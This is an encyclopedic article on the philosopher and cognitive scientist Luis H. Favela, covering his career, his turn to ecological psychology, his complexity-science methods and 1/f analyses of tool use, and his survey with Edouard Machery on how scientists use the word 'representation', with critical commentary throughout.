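# Luis H. Favela: career and work in philosophy and cognitive science

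## Education, academic posts and the turn to ecological psychology

Luis H. Favela is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Indiana University Bloomington. He argues that minds are systems spanning brain, body and environment, and that scientists should study them with the mathematics of complex systems, whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts. He also doubts that brain science needs the concept of representations, which are inner states that stand for something else and can be inaccurate. His publications include a 2014 proposal for a neuroscience that does not assume representations, a survey of how researchers use the word "representation", written with the philosopher Edouard Machery, and the book *The Ecological Brain* (2024), in which he tries to reconcile neuroscience with ecological psychology. James and Eleanor Gibson developed ecological psychology in the mid-20th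 century, and its followers explain perception and action by the relation between an organism and its environment.

### Degrees and posts

Favela earned a bachelor's degree in English and philosophy from the University of San Diego in 2004 and a master's in philosophy from San Diego State University in 2009. He then moved to the University of Cincinnati, where, according to Indiana University Bloomington's *Luis H Favela*, he earned a master's in philosophy in 2012, a master's in experimental psychology in 2014 and a doctorate in philosophy in 2015. His main adviser was Tony Chemero, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. In his dissertation, *Understanding Cognition via Complexity Science* (2015), Favela argued that mechanistic explanations, which explain an ability through a system's parts and how they work together, cannot even in principle explain some kinds of cognition.

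He joined the University of Central Florida (UCF) in the year of his doctorate. UCF's *138 faculty promoted across the university* records that the trustees granted him tenure on April 22, 2021, and that his promotion from assistant to associate professor took effect that August. From 2016 to 2019 he was secretary-treasurer of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, succeeding Chemero. The Center for Philosophy of Science's *Luis Favela* also lists an associate editorship at the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*, a fellowship at Duke University's Summer Seminars in Neuroscience and Philosophy, a university-wide award for mentoring undergraduate research, and a stay as a visiting researcher in computational neuroscientist Olaf Sporns's Indiana laboratory.

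Favela was a visiting fellow at the University of Pittsburgh's Center in the autumn of 2019. His project there was a collaboration with the Indiana physicist John Beggs on "universality classes" in neuroscience (UCF, 2019). Physicists put systems in the same universality class when the systems behave alike near a critical point, whatever they are made of. Favela and Beggs wanted to show scientists how to apply the idea to brains, and to persuade philosophers that it justifies explanations that do not refer to a system's individual parts.

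In 2022 the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American foundation, chose Favela, along with 50 others, for a three-year fellowship in its Scialog programme on the molecular basis of cognition. He told UCF that very few philosophers had ever received one. He and a neurobiologist from Boston University competed for $110,000 in research money with a proposal to test a "fractal brain hypothesis" against detailed data on the brain's anatomy, molecules and activity.

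Indiana University Bloomington announced Favela's arrival on August 5, 2024, in *Welcome to our newest faculty member, Louie Favela*. He is an associate professor in its Department of History and Philosophy of Science and Medicine and its Cognitive Science Program, and the department's *Core Faculty* list for the 2025–26 academic year still gives that rank. His research interests include the history of psychology, applied ethics, fractal data analysis and devices that substitute one sense for another.

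### The argument for cognitivism

Favela now opposes cognitivism, the view that thinking is computation over representations inside the head, but he described his younger self as a brain-focused cognitivist in *BI 190 Luis Favela* (2024), an interview for the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired. According to cognitivism, the senses deliver signals, the brain uses them to build an inner description of the world, and further processing of that description determines what to do. Favela's early influences included Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who wanted neuroscience to inform the philosophy of mind even where its findings conflict with intuition.

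Cognitivists have a serious argument for putting so much inside the head, and Favela presents it before he attacks it. In this argument from the poverty of the stimulus, they claim that what reaches an organism from outside is too meagre to account for what the organism can do, so the organism must supply the rest itself. The argument comes from linguistics. Children learn to speak very fast and can soon put together a seemingly endless variety of sentences, which they could not have picked up from their parents even if the parents talked all day and night. The linguists concluded that some of the ability must be innate.

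Favela credits the vision scientist David Marr with a version of the argument for sight. Suppose someone looks at a place where two walls meet, and the edges form a V with a line running down from its point. A corner that juts out towards the viewer and a corner that recedes can both produce those lines on the flat retina, yet people see one or the other without hesitation. Marr's side argues that because the image fits both corners, the visual system must apply a stored rule about what such angles usually mean. On this view, applying a rule to an image to work out the scene behind it is computation over representations.

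### What changed his mind

At Cincinnati, Favela met ecological psychologists and researchers who modelled behaviour as a dynamical system, using equations for how its state changes over time. At first he thought they could not be right. In Brain Inspired's *BI 232 How Should Neuroscience Integrate with Ecological Psychology?* (2026), he recalled a perception course whose teacher announced early on that brains do not exist and that the classroom was "the place where representations come to die". Students read 400 or 500 pages a week, then sat in a half circle while the professor questioned them one at a time. Favela jokes about indoctrination, but he also says it took months of reading before he saw why anyone would leave the brain out.

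The Gibsonians took a hard line partly because psychologists in the mid-20th century were excited about computers and what went on inside the head, and they wanted to keep attention on the body and the environment. James Gibson thought that pressing buttons at a screen in a cubicle was unlike anything a bird does in flight or a person does on a walk. He wanted psychologists to study the organism and its environment as a single system.

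The rest of the reason was ecological psychology's answer to the poverty argument, which begins by asking where the cognitivist's rules come from. If evolution or learning put them there, that needs its own explanation, and until somebody gives one the rules are, as Favela puts it, a free lunch. Ecological psychologists also point out that animals with much simpler nervous systems get around perfectly well, apparently without heavy processing. But their main objection is that the argument starts from a single still image, as in Marr's corner puzzle, while animals move. When a viewer steps to the side, the image of a jutting corner changes differently from that of a receding one. Favela's own example is the view from a car, where the road alongside rushes past and distant things hardly move, a difference that a viewer can't see in a single glance.

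Even a still scene has more structure than the argument allows. Matthieu de Wit, a psychologist who took part in the 2026 conversation, gave the example of a beach. The sand is about equally coarse all over, so an observer can judge the relative size of two objects standing on it by how much sand each one hides. Ecological psychologists accept that this works only because natural textures tend to be regular, and that an altered surface would mislead the observer, but their claim concerns the environments in which organisms actually live.

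Direct perception is the claim that organisms perceive by picking up information in the environment, without building an inner model of it. By "information", Favela and his colleagues mean patterns in light, sound and airborne chemicals that depend in a lawful way on the layout of the surroundings. He contrasts direct perception with the popular theory of predictive processing, in which the brain predicts the world and corrects its predictions when they fail. His own formulation, that perception needs "minimal to no transformations", allows for some transformations, and a cognitivist could fairly ask how many.

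### Gibson and the landing aircraft

Favela usually illustrates ecological psychology with a story about Gibson's work for the US Army in the Second World War. As he tells it to Brain Inspired, the Army asked Gibson to help pilots who could take off and drop their bombs but had trouble landing. In the training manuals, Gibson found instructions to picture the plane and the ground as objects in an abstract three-dimensional space, a certain number of units apart. The pilots he interviewed talked as if the plane were an extension of their own bodies. They attended to optic flow, the streaming of the visual scene that speeds up when the plane does. When pilots thought about landing in that way, relative to themselves, their landings improved greatly.

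The geometry behind the story is sound. For a pilot flying in a straight line at speed v, a point on the ground at distance d moves across the visual field at a rate

ω = (v / d) · sin θ

where θ is the angle between the direction of the point and the direction of flight. At θ = 0 the rate is zero. The spot the plane is heading for therefore stays still while everything around it spreads outwards, and a pilot can find the aim point by looking for the centre of the expansion, with no coordinates and no sums.

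In the formula, ω does not change if speed and distance both double, so a fast plane high up and a slow plane low down can produce the same flow. Gibson noticed this and wrote that it made speed or altitude hard to judge alone. A Gibsonian can answer that the pilot may not need to know either one separately, since d / v is roughly the time left before contact, which is what matters for deciding when to pull up. Still, how much useful information optic flow provides depends on the task.

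Historians describe Gibson's wartime work differently. In *Optic Flow*, Niehorster (2021) says his job was to select and train aircrew, for which he ran a unit that made film tests. Hochberg, in *James Jerome Gibson*, likewise says he developed visual aptitude tests to screen applicants. For one of these, the Landing Judgment Test, Gibson's unit moved a camera down towards a model airfield and asked students which of five lettered points it was approaching, so guessing would give 20% correct. A group of 84 students got 37% right at first. They then learned to look for the point that does not move, with the correct answer given after each practice trial, and got 48% right on the next set. Another 66 students, who had no such instruction, averaged 39% and did not improve over 45 trials.

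So there is evidence that people can learn to use the flow pattern, which supports the lesson Favela draws. But the improvement was 11 percentage points at judging films of a descent far steeper than a real one, which falls well short of showing that pilots land much better. The idea did not come from Gibson alone. Niehorster traces it to John MacCurdy, a psychologist who advised the Royal Air Force and had a theory of landing based on visual motion by the late 1920s, and to Gwilym Grindley, who worked out the geometry in a secret British report of 1942. Gibson summarised that report for his commanding officer the same year. Niehorster nevertheless concludes that Gibson's theory was not derivative, and Gibson had already published in 1938 on how drivers see a safe path ahead.

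### Affordances, and the way back to the brain

The best-known concept in ecological psychology is the affordance, an opportunity for action that an environment offers a particular organism. A cup affords grasping to an animal with a suitable hand, and a gap affords passage to anyone narrow enough. Hochberg stresses that affordances exist in the world and are not mental structures, although they can be defined only in terms of what a given animal needs and can do.

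Favela objects to how some neuroscientists use the term "affordance". The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience, a large research programme, proposes that one of the brain's core functions is to encode affordances. Favela told Brain Inspired that this makes him cringe, because encoding is a cognitivist idea, whereas ecological psychologists hold that organisms perceive affordances directly. Vicente Raja, who also studied under Chemero, gave a better reason to care about the distinction. He said that affordances are interesting because patterns in the environment specify them, and that without this claim they are properties like any other, which a brain would have to infer.

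Favela later revised the views he had formed at Cincinnati. He describes a pendulum that swung from all brain to no brain and then part of the way back. Critics had long complained that Gibson left the organism's head practically empty, and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram compared its contents to foam rubber. Gibson described the nervous system's activity as "resonance" with information in the environment, but Favela thinks this metaphor explains nothing. He says that Gibsonians, who accused cognitivists of taking a free lunch, should not take one themselves by declaring that nothing important happens in the brain.

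Memory is a harder case for him. The host of the 2024 interview asked how a person can look at a mug, shut their eyes and reach for it. Favela answered that they do it out of habit, which is plausible for a quick movement to a familiar object. The host then added a three-second delay, which seems to require something to keep track of where the mug is, and the conversation moved on before Favela addressed it. The linguists' version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is also unrefuted, since a child learning grammar cannot solve the problem by moving to get a better view.

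Favela's published claims are more modest than the slogans of his old seminar. In *“Cognition” And Dynamical Cognitive Science*, Favela and Martin (2017) say that some cognition is probably representational and confined to the head, but argue that much of it is neither. Favela now wants to find out what neurons do while an organism perceives an affordance, and to explain it in a way that is compatible with direct perception.

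## Complexity science as a common method for studying minds

Favela was still a doctoral student when he published his first plan for bringing the brain into the psychology he had learned at Cincinnati. In *Radical embodied cognitive neuroscience*, Favela (2014) began with the problem that neuroscientists were collecting more data than they could make sense of. A very detailed three-dimensional model of a single human brain, for example, might take up about 21,000 terabytes. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski had already described neuroscience as "data rich, but theory poor" in the early 1990s. More recently, the US National Science Foundation had identified the need for a common theoretical language for every scale of brain research, and for ways to reduce "Big Data" to "Small Data". Favela pointed out that both tasks get harder if minds span brain, body and environment, because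 researchers then have to combine brain data with recordings of movement and studies of social networks.

Favela proposed combining the methods of dynamical systems theory, which researchers at Cincinnati were already using to model behaviour, with the theory of self-organized criticality. Self-organized criticality is the tendency of some systems to settle, without a controller, near a point where a small event can set off effects of any size. Favela hoped that scientists could apply the two together to anything from a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, to a conversation between two people.

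### The difference from Chemero's programme

The name of the proposal adapts "radical embodied cognitive science", the programme of Favela's adviser Tony Chemero. Both men deny that explaining cognition requires inner computations and representations. They also count the body and environment as parts of the cognitive system and use dynamical systems theory. But Chemero gets his ideas about what to test from affordances, which exist only at a certain scale. Favela (2018) points out in *An Introduction to Radical Embodied Cognitive Neuroscience* that a cup no longer affords grasping at the scale of a cell or a city. A programme that studies only affordances will therefore explain little about neurons.

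Chemero accepted that brains are important, but he thought ecological psychologists had much more work to do before they could join forces with enactive cognitive science, a neighbouring approach that does include research on the nervous system. Favela thought the tools for a single framework already existed. He was even willing to do without a theory of affordances, although affordances are central to his present aims.

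### Models inside models

To show that one method can serve at every scale, Favela nests models, so that the output of a small-scale model becomes a single term in a larger one. He starts with the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's model of the current that synapses send into a neuron:

I = Σ gᵢ(t) · (Eᵢ − v)

Here v is the neuron's voltage, gᵢ(t) is how easily current passes through receptors of type i at time t, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which that current would stop. The term I then appears in Izhikevich's model of the whole neuron:

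C · dv/dt = k(v − v_rest)(v − v_thresh) − u + I

C and k are fixed properties of the cell, v_rest and v_thresh are its resting and threshold voltages, and u is a variable that describes the cell's recovery after it fires. A researcher who wants to know about the receptors can examine what makes up I, while one who only wants to know when the neuron fires can simply measure it. Favela argues that the neuron model would still explain the firing even if nobody had yet discovered the receptors.

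From there he moves up to the activity in one small cube of a brain scan, then to networks of neurons, and then to pairs of networks or people. For an animal and its environment he borrows two equations from the cognitive scientist Randall Beer:

dX_A/dt = A(X_A; S(X_E))

dX_E/dt = E(X_E; M(X_A))

In these equations, X_A is the state of the animal, X_E is the state of the environment, S is what the animal senses, and M is what it does. Each equation contains the other's state, so the two must be solved together. Favela concludes from this kind of coupling that the animal and its environment are a single system, but the mathematics alone doesn't establish this. The Earth and the Moon are also coupled, and astronomers treat them as one system or two depending on what they want to know. Favela's other claim, that researchers may draw the borders of cognition wherever it suits their question,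 is easier to defend.

One link in the chain of models is also weak. Favela equates the rate of change of a simulated scanner signal with a variable in the network model that changes exactly as a cell's voltage does, though these are different quantities. He admits that the step up to coupled networks is speculative, but this problem arises at a lower level.

In *Putting reins on the brain. How the body and environment use it*, published in the same journal two days later, Dotov (2014) raised a more basic question: why did the many researchers who had long modelled brains as dynamical systems without any radical commitments need the new framework? Scientists who believe in representations can use Izhikevich's equations just as well.

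### Criticality

Favela's main addition to the existing models was the guiding theory. Suppose that each event in a system, such as a neuron firing, triggers on average m further events. Those trigger m² more, and so on, so the expected total from one event is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. If m is 0.9, one event yields 10 in total, counting itself. At 0.99 it yields 100, and at 1 the expected total has no limit. This last case is the critical state. Below it activity dies out fairly soon, and above it activity can keep growing until something stops it.

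Although the average cascade size at the critical point is unlimited, most cascades are small and a few are enormous. In the standard mathematical model, the probability of a large cascade of size s is roughly proportional to s^(−3/2). This is a power law, so each time the size doubles, the probability falls to about 35% of what it was, whether from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000. Physicists call this pattern scale-free because no size is typical. But when m is 0.9, cascades of more than a few thousand events almost never happen.

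Self-organization is what brings a system to this point without anyone adjusting m. The physicist Per Bak and his colleagues illustrated it in the late 1980s with a pile of sand. As grains land on the pile it gets steeper until some of the sand slides, which flattens it, and then new grains make it steeper again. The pile stays near the slope at which one more grain may move nothing or start an avalanche of any size. (Favela writes that the slope follows a power law, but in Bak's model it is the avalanches that do.)

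According to Favela, minds, like the sandpile, are ordered enough to keep their structure and disordered enough to adapt. He cites signs of criticality in networks of cortical neurons, in the spontaneous brain activity of cats and monkeys, and in people walking or mentally rotating an image. He also describes a simulation by Anna Levina and colleagues in which more realistic synapses made avalanches a network's normal behaviour rather than an occasional event. By his 2018 introduction, Favela had broadened the theory to universality classes, the subject of his later project with John Beggs.

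### From 1/f signals to a single system

Researchers can record avalanches in a dish of neurons, but when they study a person walking or waving a stick, they usually look at how some measurement fluctuates over time. In a 1/f signal, or pink noise, the power of the fluctuations at frequency f is proportional to 1/f, so slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. White noise has the same power at every frequency, and each value is independent of the one before. Brown noise is the path of a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step.

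Detrended fluctuation analysis puts a number on these differences. The analyst usually turns the measurements into a running total, cuts it into windows of equal length, fits a straight line to each window and calculates how far the data typically stray from the lines. The analyst then repeats this with longer windows. If the signal is self-similar, meaning that it has the same statistical structure at different scales, the typical deviation F grows with the window length n as

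F(n) ∝ n^H

The exponent H is about 0.5 for white noise, 1 for pink noise and 1.5 for brown noise. Doubling the window's length therefore multiplies the deviation by about 1.4 in white noise, 2 in pink noise and 2.8 in brown noise.

Guy Van Orden, a psychologist at Cincinnati, and his colleagues connected these signals to the structure of the mind. In a component-dominant system, each part has a fixed function, and these functions together produce the system's behaviour. In an interaction-dominant system, the parts keep changing one another's behaviour, so their functions are not fixed. Van Orden's group argued that 1/f signals are a signature of interaction dominance, because processes at every timescale affect each other.

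In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (2010), Dotov, Nie and Chemero extended the argument to tools. They reasoned that if 1/f noise appears where the hand meets a tool, then the person and the tool form one interaction-dominant system. Student participants used a computer mouse to herd a moving dot while counting backwards by three. About 30 seconds into each one-minute trial, the link between mouse and pointer was disrupted for a few seconds. The hand movements had a 1/f-type structure while the mouse worked, and that structure weakened when the mouse malfunctioned.

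### The 2021 tool-use experiment

In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* (2021), Favela, Mary Jean Amon, Lorena Lobo and Chemero used the same reasoning to test extended cognition, the claim that a cognitive system can include things outside the body. Amon studies human behaviour with similar methods. The four complained that philosophers had mostly argued about extended cognition from intuitions and thought experiments.

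Twenty-seven undergraduates stood 76 cm from a doorway with sliding panels set to leave an opening 40 to 75 cm wide. They judged whether they could walk through comfortably without turning their shoulders. They did this in three conditions, which were by sight, blindfolded with a wooden rod 121.5 cm long, and blindfolded with the Enactive Torch, a hand-held device that measures distance with infrared light and makes a wrist strap vibrate more strongly when a surface is near. Each student judged eight widths twice in every condition, and a motion-capture system recorded the position of a marker on the hand 100 times a second. Only 19 students had enough usable movement data for the analysis.

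Favela and others had already analysed the judgements in 2018. The width at which students switched from "no" to "yes" was statistically equivalent in all three conditions. When the results for the two tools were combined, students were more accurate with the tools than by sight, though they felt less confident.

The mean exponents in *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems* were 1.29 for the rod and 1.27 for the torch. They did not vary reliably with the width of the opening, the student's answer or confidence, or the number of trials completed. Other measures did differ between the tools. Multifractal analysis, which estimates different exponents for small and large fluctuations, gave a wider range for the torch (1.52, against 1.35 for the rod). The hand also returned to earlier positions less often with the torch, which seems to have encouraged more exploration.

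Favela and colleagues conclude that a person with a tool can be an extended cognitive system. They argue that well-functioning single systems, such as a healthy heart, have self-similar fluctuations, and that people using the rod or torch have them too. They add that no single form of self-similarity is enough to prove this conclusion.

Their data do not fully support this conclusion. An exponent of 1.28 is slightly nearer to brown noise than to pink, so calling it 1/f scaling is generous. The analysis used windows of only 0.04 to 1.28 seconds, and over such short times a hand's position must depend on where it has just been, because an arm has mass and cannot change position instantly. The experiment also had no condition in which students moved an empty hand or the tool stopped working. If blindfolded people waving an empty hand also produced exponents near 1.3, the result would be explained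 by how arms move.

The researchers also took the stable exponents as a sign that people incorporate new tools readily, yet the students' movements became more repetitive over the trials, which looks like some kind of learning. The finding that people can judge openings well with an unfamiliar device is more secure, but a cognitivist can explain it by saying that the brain adds the tool to its representation of the body. Favela and colleagues acknowledge this explanation and let readers choose between it and the one they propose. They also warn that, as far as they know, nobody had replicated any of the few direct experiments on extended cognition.

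### Other ways to get a 1/f signal

A more general problem with the inference is that a system of separate components can also produce 1/f signals. For example, suppose three independent sources of noise are equally strong, but their fluctuations stay correlated for up to a tenth of a second, one second and ten seconds respectively. Their sum is close to a 1/f signal over a wide range of frequencies. A person has many processes that run at different speeds, from muscle tremor to shifts of attention.

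Favela conceded in 2014 that scientists can build artificial systems with 1/f signals, but replied that the signals are so common in nature that something like self-organized criticality is a reasonable explanation. But the more common they are, the less we can learn from them about minds in particular, and Favela and his co-authors themselves list the World Wide Web among self-similar systems. The experiment with the faulty mouse is better evidence, since Dotov and colleagues predicted a specific change and found it. But people struggling with a broken mouse move differently, so a theory of separate components would also predict a change in the fluctuations.

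### Whether dynamical models explain

Another objection to the method itself is that a dynamical model may fit what a system does without explaining it. Gervais discusses this "mere description" worry in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*. A tide table, for instance, predicts high water very well but doesn't mention the Moon's gravity, which helps cause it. Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation hold that equations explain behaviour only when their terms correspond to the parts of a mechanism and what those parts do.

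In *Explanatory Pluralism*, Favela and Chemero (2021) reply that this standard is too narrow. They argue that much research in the life sciences does not fit it, and that many phenomena benefit from more than one kind of explanation, even at a single scale. For example, they apply both mechanistic and dynamical explanations to a flock of birds. A mechanistic explanation of a flock would typically describe how each bird responds to its neighbours, while a dynamical one might follow a property of the whole flock, such as how closely the birds' directions agree. This position is milder than the one in Favela's dissertation, *Understanding Cognition via Complexity Science*, which ruled out mechanistic explanations of some cognition.

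Pluralism does not settle whether a particular dynamical model explains anything, and some explain much more than others. In one of Favela's examples, people wag their two index fingers in alternation and gradually speed up, until the fingers suddenly start moving in step. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this in 1985 with an equation for the timing of one finger relative to the other. With random noise added, the equation implies that the timing should become more erratic just before the switch, and experimenters found that it does. The model contains no neurons or muscles, but it predicts what will happen when someone changes the speed. The exponents from the rod and the torch don't support predictions of this kind, because they summarise movements that people have already made.

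### Dynamics, complexity and emergence

Favela published several papers on these methods in 2020. *Cognitive science as complexity science* starts from the uncontroversial point that cognitive scientists study many complex phenomena. He also argued that year that neuroscientists who take up dynamical systems theory are returning to an old practice. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse with four linked differential equations. Richard FitzHugh and Jin-ichi Nagumo later reduced these to two, so a researcher can see all of the model's behaviour on a two-dimensional graph. The history is right, but mechanists can also cite it in support of their view. Terms in Hodgkin and Huxley's equations stand for currents of sodium and potassium ions, which are parts of a mechanism, and the simpler version leaves out some of that biological detail.

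Favela's more ambitious claim was about movement. Neuroscientists traditionally asked what a single neuron in the motor cortex encodes, such as the speed of a limb. Many now study the activity r of a whole population of neurons with an equation of the form

dr/dt = h(r) + u

where h is the effect of the local circuits and u is input from elsewhere. They ask how the population generates the pattern of activity that the muscles need. Favela thinks that this makes it unnecessary to mention representations. The equation certainly lets researchers leave them out, but if someone is reaching for a target, u has to depend on where the target is, and a cognitivist would say that this is where the representation comes in.

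In *Reframing Cognitive Science as a Complexity Science* (2023), Favela and Amon extended the argument to all of cognitive science. They say that complexity science gives researchers precise, quantitative ways to use concepts such as nonlinearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes, and emergence, where a whole has properties that its parts lack. Van Orden and Stephen (2012) had already written about cognition in similar terms, drawing on the physics of systems far from equilibrium. Favela and Amon conclude that if cognitive systems are complex systems, complexity science should be central to cognitive science. Few cognitive scientists would deny that brains are complex, but some might dispute that this determines the choice of method, since a complex system can also have parts with fixed functions that researchers can study one at a time.

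Favela has since returned to emergence in *Emergence Makes the Science of Radical Embodiment Effective*, listed as forthcoming in *Topoi* (PhilPeople, *Department of History and Philosophy of Science and Medicine*). Whether a radical embodied science needs emergence depends partly on what "emergence" means. In *The emergence of emergentism in cognitive science*, Paternoster (2019) distinguishes an epistemological thesis, about what scientists can know or explain, from a metaphysical one, about what exists. He takes emergentism in the metaphysical sense and is therefore more inclined to say that radical embodied cognitive science is not committed to it. The epistemological thesis is enough to justify Favela's nested models, in which a researcher ignores the receptors because the neuron's behaviour is easier to understand without them, but it would not be enough to justify the stronger claim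 in his dissertation.

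## A survey of what scientists mean by "representation"

Favela's disputes with cognitivists are often about whether some piece of brain activity is a representation, an inner state that stands for something else. Other philosophers told him that everyone knew what neuroscientists meant by the word. He doubted it, and he and Edouard Machery, who directs the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science, decided to find out. Apart from a 2017 survey by Vilarroya, there was hardly any systematic evidence of how neuroscientists understood the term.

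*Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery 2023) begins with examples of loose usage. One article on finger movement describes things as "well-represented in neural state space", and another, on neural network models, refers to "structured symbolic representations". A reader can't tell whether a structured symbolic representation could be an example of something being represented in neural state space, or whether that question even makes sense. Favela and Machery count a concept as precise if researchers have some idea of what it takes for the concept to apply and what follows when it does. They did not ask for a definition, since few scientific concepts have one.

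### How the survey worked

Favela and Machery borrowed a method from linguistics called elicitation, in which people use a word in a realistic situation instead of explaining what they mean by it. Research assistants collected email addresses from university websites, eventually focusing on the United States. Favela and Machery then sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised the survey on blogs, mailing lists and social media. 736 people completed it.

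The analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Favela and Machery excluded anyone below graduate-student level, anyone who could not say at the end what the survey had been about, and anyone who gave the same rating throughout. They also excluded people who called themselves cognitive scientists because only 52 had finished the survey, a departure from their preregistered plan.

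Each respondent read about four imaginary experiments in random order. In one, volunteers look at alternating pictures of faces and houses while a microelectrode records from single neurons in the fusiform face area, a brain region known for responding to faces. Respondents saw sample pictures, the electrode, the location of the region and a graph of its activity over time. They then rated six descriptions of the activity on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

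In three of the descriptions, the activity represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. Favela and Machery call these descriptions intentional, which in philosophy means that the descriptions treat the activity as standing for something, as a symbol does. Two more, "responds to" and "processes", are causal. Favela and Machery included the last, "carries information about", to see which of the others it would resemble.

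They set the threshold for statistical significance at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, and treated results between the two as suggestive. They reported most effect sizes as η², the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for.

### The four studies

In Study 1, some respondents read about a single neuron and others about the whole face area, measured with a brain scanner. This difference in scale had almost no effect on the ratings (η² of 0.001 or less, p = 0.06), whereas the choice of description had a large effect (η² = 0.2). Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". For "represents", "is about" and "identifies", their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not come from two confident, opposing groups. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists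 would treat all six descriptions alike, so this result surprised them.

In Study 2 the face area responded either to faces only or to both faces and houses. Across all six descriptions, people agreed more when the response was specific to faces (η² = 0.03). For "represents" alone, Favela and Machery report a difference of 0.3 standard deviations among psychologists (p < 0.001) and 0.1 among neuroscientists (p = 0.059), and conclude that they have evidence of a difference only among psychologists. Both differences look too small. With about 80 psychologists in each group, the published t value of 5.7 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, and the same calculation gives about 0.3 for neuroscientists. Neuroscientists may therefore care about specificity too, though less.

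Study 3 tested whether participants' ratings depend on the rest of the brain using an area's activity. One group learned only that the area's activity matched the appearance of faces, while the other also saw how the area fits into a wider network. The extra information had a suggestive but tiny effect on the ratings as a whole (η² = 0.002, p = 0.009) and no detectable effect on ratings of "represents". This result is awkward for the many philosophers who think a system must use a state for that state to represent anything.

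In Study 4, all respondents read the same story, in which a brain area that responds to faces responds once to a house. Favela and Machery expected scientists to agree that the brain had misrepresented the house. On average, neuroscientists and psychologists disagreed, and philosophers were less reluctant to agree (η² = 0.02 for discipline). The choice of description accounted for only 2% of the variation in this study, about a tenth of its share in the other studies. Respondents seem to have resisted calling the activity a mistake almost regardless of the wording, which makes it harder to attribute their reluctance to the concept of representation in particular.

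The main analyses also have a problem. The 520 respondents gave 3,120 ratings in each study, and the published degrees of freedom (3,083 in the first three) suggest that Favela and Machery treated nearly every rating as if it came from a different person. This would make differences between disciplines, or between versions of a story, look more certain than they are. The overall effect of specificity is probably large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the effect of function may not be.

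### What "yes" meant

Towards the end of the survey, respondents answered yes or no to the question "Does cognition involve representations?" An overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said yes. Favela and Machery compare this with the lukewarm ratings and conclude that researchers are committed to a concept they do not know how to apply.

The two results are compatible, however. Someone can be sure that remembering a face involves a representation and still doubt that a burst of activity in the face area is one. Favela and Machery summarized the project in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, published on The Brains Blog in January 2024. In a comment on it, Inman Harvey, a long-standing critic of the concept, pointed out that researchers who answer yes can disagree without noticing. Some think of representations as things that explain cognition, while others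 think of them as something that a theory of cognition has to explain.

### Maps and smoke

The result on misrepresentation matters because most philosophers think that a representation must be able to be wrong. A map of Paris, for example, can put a bridge in the wrong place. Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but philosophers call these natural signs, which can't be wrong. If a machine at a concert produces smoke and someone runs for the exit, that person has misread the smoke.

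Suppose the face area becomes active when someone looks at a house. If its activity is like a map, it misrepresents the house as a face. If it is like smoke, it shows only that one of its causes is present, and houses are among those causes. Favela and Machery infer that researchers who won't speak of error are using one word for both kinds of thing. They therefore call the concept "confused", and they call it "unclear" because of the hesitant answers in the other studies.

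*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of why carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet the activity in their visual system carries just as much information about the object's position as anyone else's. A scientist who defines a representation as any state that carries information therefore cannot say what went wrong.

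But a reader of the blog suggested a simpler reason for respondents' reluctance, which was that scientists might want to know much more about what a brain area does before calling its response a mistake. Favela and Machery conceded that their data could not rule this out. Their only counter-evidence was that the area is famous for processing faces, so responding to a house does not seem to be its function.

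The survey has other limits. Nearly nine in ten of the neuroscientists and psychologists worked in the United States, as did 56% of the philosophers. The survey had too few participants to compare subfields such as molecular and computational neuroscience, and hardly any from artificial intelligence. All four stories were about perception, with the stimulus in front of the volunteer. None involved remembering or imagining something absent, where the case for representations is usually stronger.

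### Early criticism

Survey respondents had to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. In *Commentary: Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Andrew Richmond (2023) accepts that they were unsure how to do this, but argues that their uncertainty is no reason to reform or abandon the concept, because scientific concepts do more than sort things. Researchers who model misinformation as a virus use the tools of epidemiology without deciding that misinformation is a virus. Others apply fluid mechanics to traffic, and asking them whether traffic is a fluid would miss the point of their models. Richmond would rather test what scientists can predict or explain when they describe brain activity as representing something.

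The 2023 article partly answers Richmond's objection. Some neuroscientists have found that brain areas for movement and perception become active when people use concepts. Their critics say this activity is incidental and the conceptual representations are elsewhere. The two sides disagree about which brain activity is a representation, so they need the concept to classify that activity. Still, Richmond is right that hesitation in a survey does not show that a concept is useless.

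Ben Baker's *Commentary on Favela and Machery* concentrates on Study 3, where "function" meant only that the activity contributes causally to a larger network. In another sense, a thing's function explains why it exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. This second sense accounts for error more easily, since a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform its function. Baker suggests comparing activity in a small process peculiar to one species with activity in a large, evolutionarily old one, to see whether scientists care what the activity is for. He calls himself a "hopeful reformer" and would reserve the word "representation" for cases with evidence of this richer kind of content.

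In *Reply to Ben Baker*, Favela and Machery doubted that a sentence about evolution would have changed anyone's ratings, though they agreed that only another survey could settle the question. They also said that readers should not take neuroscientists literally when they ascribe content to brain states, which is a considerable concession to anyone who thinks the word "representation" does no harm.

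In *Representation Crisis*, Hipólito (2024) placed the survey results alongside psychology's reliance on Western volunteers and its replication crisis, and argued that funding, journals and peer review sustain cognitivism. In her view, the scientists' caution supports embodied approaches to the mind, which treat mental representation as a skill people acquire through their culture. But a survey of how scientists use a word can't show what brains contain, and almost all the respondents said that cognition involves representations.

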